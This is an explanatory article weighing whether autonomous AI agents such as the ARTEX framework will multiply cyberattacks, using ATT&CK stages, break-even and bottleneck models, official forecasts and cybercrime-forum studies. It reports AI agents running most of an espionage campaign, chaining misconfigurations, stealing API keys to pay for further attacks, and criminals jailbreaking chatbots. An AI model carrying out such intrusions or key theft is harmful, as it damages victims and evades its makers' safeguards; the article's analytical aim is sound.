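# Autonomous AI agents and the rate of cyberattacks

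## What counts as an attack, and what an AI agent changes

A cyberattack is a hostile action meant to get into a computer system, steal from it or stop it working. For decades people ran such attacks largely by hand, using software for the repetitive parts. Since 2025 some attackers have passed much more of the work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) connected to tools, so that it can plan and take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Specialists disagree about whether agents will multiply the number of attacks, by how much, and for how long. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because people use "attack" for both a check for weaknesses and a successful break-in.

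Instead of building agents from scratch, attackers can use an agentic offensive framework, which is software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an intrusion. Developers usually intend these frameworks for authorised security testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its network and report the vulnerabilities. ARTEX is the best-known framework. A framework needs a language model, which can be a commercial model accessed through its maker's service or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the maker's control.

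### One intrusion, from first look to stolen files

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, which sorts them under 14 aims, or "tactics". Most of the 14 would appear in a break-in at, say, a parts supplier with 300 staff, a remote-access portal for home workers, and a web server that nobody has updated since the spring.

The attacker begins with reconnaissance, finding out which of the supplier's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works there. The attacker then needs a way in. This may be a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, and the old web server probably has several. It may also be a stolen password, or an employee who falls for a fake message. Sending such messages is called phishing, a form of social engineering. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual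 review*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote service.

Once inside, the attacker runs some code, sets up a way to return, and looks for an account with more privileges. The attacker then moves from the first machine to others (lateral movement), mapping the network and searching for passwords along the way. Finally, the attacker gathers the valuable files and copies them out (exfiltration). A ransomware gang would then encrypt the originals and demand payment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which builds its risk models on the ATT&CK scheme, notes that real attackers skip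 tactics, repeat them and use them out of order.

Much of this was automatic long before language models, and a guest commentary for RUSI, the British defence think tank, notes that automation in cybersecurity is not new. Scanners could already sweep the internet for machines running a particular product. Other programs tried leaked passwords on login pages, sent phishing mail in bulk, or aimed one known attack at every machine that looked vulnerable. Worms such as WannaCry, in 2017, spread from computer to computer without anyone directing them. But all these programs followed a sequence fixed in advance. When a program met something its author had not foreseen, it stopped or carried on uselessly, and a person had to look at the result and decide what to do.

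The middle of an intrusion consists largely of such moments, because every network has its own layout. That is probably why the NCSC once expected AI to help so little there. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, includes a table estimating how much AI would help with each step over two years. For phishing and other social engineering, the NCSC expected a clear gain for every kind of attacker, and a "significant" one for novices. For lateral movement, it expected minimal gains for skilled attackers and none for novices.

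Agents affect this part of the work. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes software that turns a goal in ordinary language into machine commands, which specialised agents then execute with minimal human involvement once someone has set the objective. The agents choose each step based on the result of the last one, and if a step fails, they try a variation. An operator can also set agents on more targets at once than one person could attack by hand. At the parts supplier, an agent that finds a password in a file can work out what it might open, whereas a simple script would do nothing with the password unless its author had planned for that.

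The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) gives much the same traits as the marks of an agent at work: faster decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and use of newly discovered credentials. (The odd phrase "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI systems, as Faisal (2026) explains in *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government*.)

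None of this requires a new method of attack. In late November 2026 the NCSC said that agents were exploiting old weaknesses and that their tools gave attackers no new capability, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. It said the changes were in speed, scale, persistence and cost. So if agents matter, their effect should appear in the numbers before it appears in the techniques, which makes it important to know which numbers to look at.

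### Four different counts

An attack attempt is any hostile action against a system, whether or not it succeeds. An intrusion is an attempt that gains unauthorised access. An incident is an intrusion or disruption that someone noticed and recorded. The word "attack" can fairly describe all three, and all three appear in the NCSC's account of the autumn's agent-run attacks. As Faisal (2026) relayed it in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, automated attempts hit many internet-facing services in quick succession, some causing downtime and others giving the attacker a foothold inside.

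Researchers count attempts with honeypots (also called canaries), decoy systems set up to attract and record attacks. Government agencies and insurers mostly hear about incidents. Nobody counts intrusions directly, because an intruder who goes undetected doesn't appear in anyone's records.

Counts of exploited vulnerabilities include each flaw once, whether it has one victim or ten thousand. A disclosed software vulnerability receives a public identifier, called a CVE. It is exploited when someone uses it against a real target, not when someone discovers it or shows in a laboratory that an attack would work. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix exists, and an n-day is one that they exploit after its disclosure. The time to exploit is the interval between disclosure and the first known exploitation. The US cyber agency CISA and the security company VulnCheck each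 keep a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEV list.

The discovery of vulnerabilities can increase faster than their exploitation. At the start of November 2026, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that big technology firms were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation.

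Even one agency's incident figures can support a large or a small count of attacks, depending on the threshold. Constantin reports that in the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant.

### Attackers, targets and success rates

A simple identity separates the ways in which agents could raise the number of break-ins:

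**intrusions per year = attackers × targets tried per attacker × chance of success per target**

Suppose 1,000 attackers each try 50 targets a year and get into 2% of them. That is 1,000 × 50 × 0.02 = 1,000 intrusions. With AI agents, each attacker tries ten times as many targets, but the success rate halves because the agents are less skilled than a person or the extra targets are harder. There are now 1,000 × 500 × 0.01 = 5,000 intrusions. The success rate would have to fall to 0.2%, a tenth of its original level, to keep the total at 1,000.

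Suppose further that victims notice and record 40% of intrusions at first, and only 20% once the volume overwhelms them. (Leave aside disruptions in which nobody gets in.) And suppose the agents rely on the same 20 well-known vulnerabilities as before. Then "how much have attacks risen?" has four correct answers:

| What someone counts | Before agents | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (targets tried) | 50,000 | 500,000 | ×10 |
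| Intrusions | 1,000 | 5,000 | ×5 |
| Incidents on record | 400 | 1,000 | ×2.5 |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 20 | 20 | none |

The recording rate could just as easily rise. If agents are noisy and victims notice 80% of intrusions, recorded incidents rise tenfold, to 4,000, while intrusions still rise only fivefold.

The identity is true by definition, so it can't settle any question by itself, but anyone who uses it has to state which factor they expect to change. The factors are not independent. If agents let thousands of novices take up hacking, the first factor rises and the average success rate may well fall.

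Murray and colleagues use nearly the same breakdown but add a fourth factor, the damage from each successful attack. This matters because five times as many intrusions into small, poor firms need not mean five times the loss. Their models also divide an attack into steps and assume that the attacker must succeed at every one, which they admit is a simplification. Under that assumption, small improvements compound. If a break-in takes five independent steps and each works half the time, about 3% of attempts succeed. If each step works 60% of the time, nearly 8% do. An agent that reworks a failed request could therefore raise the chance of success as well as the number of targets.

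Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change one kind of ransomware attack. Their answers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than for probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attempts has no such limit. Still, the experts disagreed most about the factors that agents could multiply most.

### More than what?

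People often ask how far agents will increase attacks "relative to current levels". In December 2026 that is an awkward baseline, because attackers already use agents and current levels include their effect. Murray and colleagues define their baseline as a world in which attackers have no AI, or AI that gives them negligible help. They estimate it using statistics mostly from the two or three years before their December 2025 report, on the grounds that models were weak then. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. On that reasoning, 2024 is a fair baseline year, but 2025 is less clearly one.

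Measuring the effect of agents requires both a baseline year and an estimate of what would have happened without them. Suppose a country had 1,000 intrusions in 2024 and 1,600 in 2026, an increase of 60%. If intrusions were already growing by 20% a year for other reasons, there would have been 1,440 in 2026 without agents, so agents raised the total by 11%. If better defences would otherwise have reduced the number to 800, agents doubled it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without agents, so any estimate of their effect depends partly on a judgement about how the number of intrusions would otherwise have changed.

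The definition also has to stay the same over time. Horne told the CYBERUK conference in 2026 that Britain was handling four nationally significant incidents a week (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). That is about 200 a year, whereas the NCSC's annual review gives 80. The two figures are very unlikely to use the same definition, so treating one as the baseline and the other as the latest reading would show a large change that never occurred.

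### The British forecasts of 2024 and 2025

Much of the public argument goes back to two NCSC forecasts. In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It published the second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. According to Tech Monitor, the minister Pat McFadden presented it as a declassified intelligence assessment showing that AI would increase the frequency and intensity of attacks.

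The adverbs in these documents have fixed meanings. British intelligence analysts use a common scale, which the government sets out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and it allows a translation into rough percentages:

| Judgement | Forecast | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks over two years | January 2024 | almost certain | 95% or more |
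| AI makes parts of an intrusion more efficient, so threats become more frequent and intense | May 2025 | almost certain | 95% or more |
| AI-enabled tools give more groups the means to intrude | May 2025 | highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stand still | May 2025 | realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | May 2025 | unlikely | 25–35% |
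| Universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | May 2025 | remote chance | 5% or less |

The analysts used "unlikely" to mean something like a one-in-three chance that advanced attacks would be fully automated by 2027, which is higher than the word suggests. The forecast also covers only advanced attacks, and an agent that breaks into an unpatched server by a well-known route might be fully automatic without being advanced. NCSC's successor report, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the projections to 2028.

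Neither of the first two forecasts says how large the increase will be. A rise of 2% or a tenfold rise would both make "almost certainly increase the volume" true. The 2024 assessment also proposes a weak test of its forecast. It says that more numerous, more complex and more damaging operations "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". They might, but they might also result from more criminals, a war, or serious flaws found in widely used software, and the volume of attacks alone is not enough to identify the cause.

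## The case that cheaper attacks mean many more attacks

The NCSC's early forecasts predicted a rise in attacks without giving its size. The economics of hacking can provide at least a rough idea of it. Breaking into a network has usually taken hours of skilled work, and few people have the skill. Criminals have therefore concentrated on the most promising victims and left most others alone, including many firms with poor security. If agents can do most of that work for the price of running a language model, a shortage of skilled attackers will no longer protect those firms.

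### When an attack pays

A criminal who wants money should attack when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

**chance of success × value of the target to the attacker > cost of the attempt**

Suppose an attempt takes $2,000 worth of a skilled person's time and works one time in ten. It pays only against targets worth more than $20,000. If agents cut the cost to $100 and succeed just as often, the threshold drops to $1,000. A parts supplier with 300 staff, whose passwords and files might fetch $5,000, was safe under the old threshold and is not under the new one. (The rule fits criminals better than spies. A government's hackers may want a ministry's emails at almost any price.)

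How many targets lie between the two thresholds depends on how value is spread. A common assumption for quantities of this sort is a power law, in which the number of targets worth more than x falls as x to the power −α. When cost falls by a factor f, the threshold falls by f too, and the number of targets above it grows by f to the power α:

| Cost falls | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
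| 5-fold | ×2.2 | ×5 | ×11 |
| 10-fold | ×3.2 | ×10 | ×32 |
| 20-fold | ×4.5 | ×20 | ×89 |

Company sizes roughly follow a power law with α near 1, so 1 is a fair first guess at α for companies' value to a thief, though that value is not the same as size.

Losses would grow much more slowly than the number of targets, because every new target is worth less than the old ones. If α = 1 and the richest target is worth 1,000 times the old threshold, a 20-fold cut in cost multiplies the number of targets by 20 but raises their combined value by only about 43%. Predictions of many more attacks and of modest extra losses could therefore both be right.

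### What an attack costs

The best-known evidence on how much human labour AI agents save attackers comes from November 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against about 30 organisations. The law firm Paul, Weiss, summarising Anthropic's report, says that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. If people did the rest, and would have done all of it without Claude, their labour per target fell five- to tenfold. This estimate is rough because the work left to people may well be the most skilled and expensive.

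Attackers also have to pay for the model. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports research by the security company Bitsight, which followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. One reseller offered GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, at $0.053 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), against $1.12 from the official service, a 21-fold discount. But even at the official price, an intrusion that used 50 million input tokens would cost only $56, far less than a skilled person's wages. Most of the saving therefore comes from replacing the person. Cheap tokens matter mainly to attackers who go after huge numbers of targets that each yield little, because $56 per intrusion could eliminate their profit.

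Some attackers seem to consider price when choosing a model. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that the FBI describes. The FBI attributes this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards.

Other costs may not fall at all. If skilled labour makes up half the cost of an attack, and turning access into money makes up the rest, agents that did the labour for free would only halve the total. Nobody appears to have published a full cost per attack, or to have measured α for the targets of cybercrime, so the table relies on guesses about both numbers and can't be used as a forecast.

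### Many targets at once

The break-even rule determines which targets are worth attacking, but attackers also have limited time. A person who can handle 50 targets a year won't attack a 51st, even if it would be profitable. Agents loosen this limit too, because one operator can run many of them at once. According to the FBI alert that Greig covers, some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

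In February 2026, Amazon published its investigation of a Russian-speaking criminal who had used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, presents the case as an example of what even unsophisticated attackers can now do. He judged that an individual or small group had reached a scale that once needed "a significantly larger and more skilled team" (The Hacker News, 2026). *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes another criminal whose agents worked at a similar pace.

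Neither case includes a comparison with a similar attack made without AI. Bulk password-guessing tools are decades old, and nobody knows how many firewalls the same person would have reached with an ordinary script.

### Systems nobody was checking

Large organisations tend to guard their main systems and forget the rest. Greig quotes the FBI's list of places where ARTEX does well, which includes supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, employee applications and old services. Agents can try all of these, while a human attacker with limited time tries the few most likely to work and then gives up.

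Suppose a company has 40 neglected systems, each with a 2% chance of offering a way in. An attacker who checks three of them has a 6% chance of finding an opening, compared with 55% for one who checks all 40. These figures assume the systems are independent, which is never quite true of systems run by one IT department.

Agents can also combine small faults. The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled attacks rapidly chain minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. It advises companies to fix any faults on the path to critical systems, not just work down a list ranked by severity. ARTEX agents can also map which organisations trust each other. If the parts supplier's portal leads into a carmaker's network, the supplier may be far more valuable to an attacker than its own files.

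Many old flaws remain unpatched. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* describes an AI-powered campaign that stole over 50,000 credentials from more than 19,000 victim servers through React2Shell, a vulnerability that had been public for about a year. The theft took ten days, according to *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) puts the number of organisations at just over 400, so counting servers instead of organisations makes this campaign look almost fifty times larger.

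### New attackers

Tools that require little skill could also increase the number of attackers. According to the FBI's alert, ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. The tool appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in August 2026. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published in early November by the security company Check Point, counts 2,557 systems that hosted it, 1,608 of them live and open to the internet. The developer has since removed the code, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. These are counts of installations, not attackers. Some presumably belong to authorised testers, and one gang may run dozens.

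The firewall case is the best evidence on what a weak attacker gains from AI. AI helped the attacker get into 600 devices. According to Amazon, as reported by Carrier Management (2026), the attacker then "largely failed" at anything beyond the most straightforward automated routes. Many such newcomers would greatly increase the number of attempted attacks, but would increase serious intrusions by less.

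Skilled attackers use the same tools. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, collected prompt logs that attackers had left on various machines. Some attackers had used AI to write sophisticated malicious code, and others to expand criminal campaigns they were already running.

### Stolen keys that pay for the next theft

From 3 October to 5 November 2026, some of Amazon's decoy systems posed as AI models. ARTEX agents treated them as real and, as Moses explains, sent them operating memory from criminal campaigns, which was in effect the attackers' working notes.

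Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that Amazon learned about from notes covering hundreds of targets. Agents searched the internet for exposed AI applications, took the keys stored inside, tested them and put the working ones in a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to access the models they needed to look for more keys. Amazon called the operation "self-sustaining". Baba Aissa (2026) describes the same loop in *Pirater pour survivre* ("hacking to survive").

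Attackers who use stolen keys pay almost nothing for the model because their victims are billed for it, which lowers the attacker's costs in the break-even rule. Thieves used a key belonging to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to consume credits worth about $600,000, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). Criminals have also begun to sell tools that run on stolen keys. Pogorelec describes one hacking tool, MONST3R-AI, whose buyer supplies the keys, a spending cap and a list of targets. Its seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

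The loop could grow the way an infection does. Let R be the value of new model access that agents steal for each dollar of access they use. If R is 1.2, $1,000 of access becomes about $6,200 after ten rounds. If R is 0.8, the supply shrinks every round, but agents still do $5,000 worth of hunting in total before the access runs out.

"Self-sustaining" implies that R was at least 1 during the weeks Amazon was watching. R is unlikely to stay at or above 1 for long, because thieves find the easiest keys first and owners cancel keys when a strange bill arrives. The agents in Amazon's records already treated any key that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value.

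### Officials who expect a rise

Horne, the NCSC's head, has made the boldest official forecast. Launching the agency's annual review on 3 November 2026, he warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months, Martin reports. His reason was that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities in neglected systems "at a scale that was once unimaginable".

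Horne spoke of a rise in incidents, which is a stronger claim than a rise in attempts. Because he said "coming months", the next annual review should show whether he was right. But his wording is imprecise, since "real prospect" is not a term on the British analysts' probability scale and any rise bigger than the previous record would count as unprecedented.

The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint warning on 22 June. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the agencies expected advanced models to increase cyber risk over the coming months, mainly by intensifying familiar kinds of attack. The statement's best-known line, "The timeline is not years, it is months", referred to a transformation of both attack and defence, not to the number of attacks.

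In its judgements for 2028, the NCSC considers it "almost certain" that AI will act as a force multiplier, Constantin reports. It rates as "highly likely" (80–90%) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, and as equally likely that China, Russia and other states will use AI routinely in their cyber operations. A single ransomware attack would make the malware judgement true, so it is weak evidence of how many attacks there will be.

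RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* contains the judgement closest to the economic argument, that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale. "Likely" means 55–75% on the British probability scale, so this is the least confident of the four judgements. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes a more general judgement with more confidence, that an increase in the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors is "highly likely", though their goals will probably stay the same.

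The FBI calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, NCSC New Zealand expects exploitation at greater speed and scale than ever before. Amazon expects a growing volume of attacks from both skilled and unskilled attackers. None of these forecasts includes an estimate of how many times more attacks there will be.

### What the 20-fold figure assumes

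The calculation depends on three doubtful assumptions: that the success rate stays constant, that defenders don't change what they do, and that thieves can sell any amount of stolen data at the old price.

Cutting the cost of an attack doesn't make it profitable if it never succeeds. The firewall attacker gave up on well-defended systems and looked for easier targets, according to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*. Amazon's decoys also recorded an ARTEX campaign that used deepfake video against the identity checks of two cryptocurrency exchanges. The checks rejected every recorded attempt, according to Digital Matters.

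Suppose agents cost a twentieth as much as a person but succeed a quarter as often. The threshold then falls fivefold instead of 20-fold, which at α = 1 means five times as many worthwhile targets. Attackers would still use people against the richest targets, where the better chance of success justifies the extra cost. If they attack every worthwhile target once, by whichever method earns more, successful intrusions rise only 1.8-fold (or 1.2-fold at α = 0.5). These estimates may be too low, since agents can retry cheaply and poorer targets tend to have weaker defences. Even so, the number of attempts could easily multiply while the number of successful intrusions less than doubles.

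After a 20-fold cut in the cost of an attack, defenders would have to put 95% of worthwhile targets out of reach at α = 1, or 78% at α = 0.5, to bring their number back to its old level. The individual remedies are often simple. Amazon saw no exploitation of FortiGate vulnerabilities in the firewall campaign, and its main advice was to take the devices' management pages off the public internet. But attackers still compromised thousands of servers through React2Shell a year after its disclosure, and firms that were never worth attacking before have had little reason to take such precautions.

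The price of stolen data should also fall if thieves sell much more of it. The reseller's 95% discount on model access may be a sign of such a glut, though it's unclear where that access came from. If the cost of an attack falls 20-fold while the typical haul loses three-quarters of its value, the effect is the same as a fivefold cut in cost. If the success rate also halves, the effect is that of a 2.5-fold cut, and the number of worthwhile targets rises by a factor of 2.5 at α = 1 and 1.6 at α = 0.5.

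This limit does not apply to some crimes. Attackers who use the keys they steal need no buyer, and ransomware gangs sell data back to its owner, who will not pay less just because other firms are also paying. Cheap agents should therefore favour extortion. On the forums that Bitsight followed, however, mentions of ransomware fell by 49% while discussion of AI grew by 45%. Pogorelec writes that takedowns and moves to closed channels probably explain part of the fall. What criminals discuss is also weak evidence of what they do.

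## The case that skill and labour are not what limits attacks

Sceptics argue that break-ins were cheap and common long before AI agents. They think criminals are short of other things, such as victims worth the trouble, ways to turn access into money, and partners who won't cheat them. If they are right, agents mostly supply skill and labour that criminals already had little trouble finding.

### Why most weak systems go unattacked

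In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why more internet users weren't hacked. About two billion people used the internet at the time, and most ignored most security advice. If a system is only as strong as its weakest link, nearly everyone should have been hacked, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked in any year below 5%.

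The weakest-link rule, they argue, describes one attacker who will try anything against one victim. Most internet criminals pick one method and use it on a huge number of people. In slightly simplified notation, their profit from N targets is:

**profit = (1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C(N)**

Here p is the chance that a given target falls for the method, G is what the attacker gains from that target, C(N) is the cost of attacking all N targets, and s is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud. The attacker can't tell in advance which targets are worth attacking, so the gains from successful attacks have to cover the cost of the failed ones. If enough people are careful, the method is unprofitable and careless people are safe from it too.

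Their best-known example is someone who uses their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, and that a script can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then works on one person in a million. If each account holds $100, the attacker gains an average of a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. If 100 criminals have the same idea, they all get into the same accounts and have to split the money.

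An attack that works can fail to spread because it succeeds too rarely, the average victim yields too little money, or too many attackers target the same people. It can also fail to spread because an easier attack exists or good fraud detection stops it. Researchers found an elegant way to make European card terminals accept a stolen card without its PIN. Thieves had little reason to use it, because American cards worked in Europe without PIN protection.

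The model covers consumers whom strangers attack for money. It explicitly excludes attackers motivated by revenge or curiosity, the most persistent attackers, and anyone after one particular victim. The 300-person parts supplier also falls outside the model, but a criminal who attacks such firms in bulk faces much the same economics.

### What agents change in the model

Agents most obviously change C(N), the cost of attacking N targets. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) separates scalable attacks such as mass phishing, whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets, from non-scalable ones such as researching someone's life to guess a password, which take effort for each target. Attacks by agents fall between the two. They need little human effort per target but use tokens on each one, so the cost still rises in proportion to N, though at a much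 lower rate than when people do the work.

Even that rate can be too high. An agent that read 10,000 tokens about each person would cost about $0.0005 per person at the underground price Bitsight found, five times what the dog's-name attack earns per person. If each account held $10,000, the attack would be very profitable until 100 rivals began competing.

Agents do more to weaken another part of the argument, Florêncio and Herley's point that people can all be sloppy and still be safe if they are sloppy in different ways. Suppose there are ten common mistakes, and a different 1% of firms makes each one. A criminal with a single method gets into 1% of firms. An agent that examines each firm and tries whatever fits could get into 10%. Such an agent is close to the old weakest-link attacker, but with a low cost per firm.

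Agents also make it easier to choose targets. In an example from Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker must therefore find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. A positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. If agents cut the cost of an attempt 20-fold, one success in 400 is enough, and the sign need only be 25 times as common. Such a sign is still hard to find, but far more criminals could find one.

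The fraud checks stay the same. A bank that blocks 90% of fraudulent transfers cuts the proceeds of every method by 90%, whether a person or an agent used it. Attackers may well collide more often, since thousands of copies of one framework, running the same few models, will tend to find the same easily breached servers.

### From access to money

"Turning access into money is a lot harder than it looks," Herley writes. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief needs a money mule, who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce, so a shortage of mules limits the business far more than a shortage of passwords. This would explain why stolen logins reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

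Those observations date from the early 2010s, when ransomware was a minor business. A gang that extorts payment in cryptocurrency needs no mule, because nobody can reverse the payment, but it still has to persuade the victim to pay. A company may spend days talking to lawyers, insurers and the police before it answers, and breaking in faster doesn't shorten that wait.

Someone then has to launder the proceeds, which seems hard to do by following standard instructions. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments made between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine fraud communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network. Posts about laundering drew a median of four comments, compared with two or three at every other stage of fraud. They may draw more comments because each case depends on where the money came from, where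 it is going and which tools are available, or because a mistake can get the funds frozen or leave a trail.

Few people handle the whole process. Of the 50,761 accounts in the study, 71.6% took part in only one of six stages, which run from hacking skills to laundering. Members of the community that discussed attacks on banks also posted in the laundering community less than a third as often as expected by chance. Only 89 accounts were active in all three later stages (forged identities, attacks on banks, and laundering) as well as an earlier one. Posting habits don't fully show who does what, since a launderer may keep quiet or use a second account. Still, most fraudsters apparently depend on criminals they don't know for part of the job, and using agents to break in faster does not make those partners more trustworthy.

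Running more operations also raises an attacker's risk of arrest. Suppose each operation carries a 1% chance of a mistake that leads to arrest. Someone who runs 50 operations a year has about a 40% chance of being arrested, and someone who runs 500 is almost certain to be. This risk matters less to gangs in countries that refuse to extradite them.

Governments don't need the money, but other things limit how many attacks they carry out. Officials have to decide which ministries and companies are worth the diplomatic risk, and analysts have to read what the hackers steal. Every extra operation also gives defenders another chance to discover the hackers' methods and block them.

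### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose agents take over 60% of the work in a crime, measured in hours, and do it 20 times faster, while the other 40% takes as long as before. A job that once took 100 hours now takes 40 + 60/20 = 43. The same gang can therefore complete

**1 / (0.4 + 0.6/20) ≈ 2.3**

times as many jobs. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Faster agents would barely help, because even if they did their part instantly, output would rise only 2.5-fold. The share of the work that agents can do matters much more than their speed:

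| Share of the work agents take over | Output if they are 20 times faster | Output if they are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | ×1.4 | ×1.4 |
| 60% | ×2.3 | ×2.5 |
| 80% | ×4.2 | ×5 |
| 90% | ×6.9 | ×10 |

Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of a Chinese espionage campaign describes the hacking operation. It probably doesn't count the hours that officials spent choosing targets or using the results, so the campaign may not belong in the bottom two rows, where the estimate would seem to put it. Nobody appears to have measured how criminals divide their hours between the steps, so the 60% is an assumption.

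The formula also assumes that the same people do every step and can spend the time agents save them on the slower steps. If specialists do different steps, the limit can be much tighter. If intruders supply ten break-ins a week and launderers can handle 12, agents that raise the supply to 200 will increase completed crimes by only 20%. The launderers could then choose the 12 richest victims out of 200, so losses might rise by far more than 20%. Their fees would also rise, which should in time attract more launderers.

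None of this limits attempts. In the same example, break-ins rise 20-fold, and intruders never make any money from 188 of each week's victims. Those firms still have to find out what happened, clean their systems and reset their passwords.

### What criminals have done with AI

Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from criminals' own forums. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used an archive of more than 100 million posts at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They selected 97,895 discussion threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and analysed 3,203 of them closely. They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and examined another 575.

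The study's title names two possible futures. In the "stand-alone complex", one person runs an automated operation that does the work of a whole crime gang. In "vibercrime", criminals use AI as ordinary programmers do, and their business stays much the same. The study found something much closer to vibercrime. Skilled coders saved time on routine programming, while novices benefited little from the tools and did better with ready-made scripts. Because such scripts were already widely available, writing code was "not a rate limiting step" for criminals who wanted to grow.

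Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with chatbots sold specially for crime, despite the excitement about them. People who said they had built one such product shut it down and admitted that anyone could get the same results by jailbreaking ChatGPT (tricking it into ignoring its restrictions). From late 2024, jailbreaks for the mainstream models became hard to find and usually stopped working within a week or so. The researchers also saw almost no talk of using agents to manage servers, run networks of hijacked computers or cash out.

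Claude became a common coding tool on the forums in early 2026. The researchers then noticed recurring posts in which someone announced a finished AI-assisted project and complained that it wasn't making money. This is what the bottleneck argument predicts. They also saw more scams among the criminals, typically fake offers of cheap Claude access.

The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that AI helped with some kinds of crime, most of all with hiding patterns that defenders look for and running social media bots used in harassment and fraud. But criminals who flooded the web with AI-written pages earned less from each page, and some romance scammers said they were losing victims to chatbots. Hughes and colleagues sum up their advice to governments, police and industry as "don't panic".

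On Dread, AI was also discussed little in the communities that deal most directly with money. Sundriyal and colleagues found AI terms in 1,102 posts and comments, 0.3% of the total. The hacking community accounted for 62% of these, while the bank-attack and laundering communities together had eight. Those two communities are small, but they would have had about 25 if AI terms had appeared there as often as in the other non-hacking communities. The search terms included ChatGPT, Claude and WormGPT, but not "agent" or DeepSeek, whose models dominate the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX. The search would therefore have missed some of the most relevant posts.

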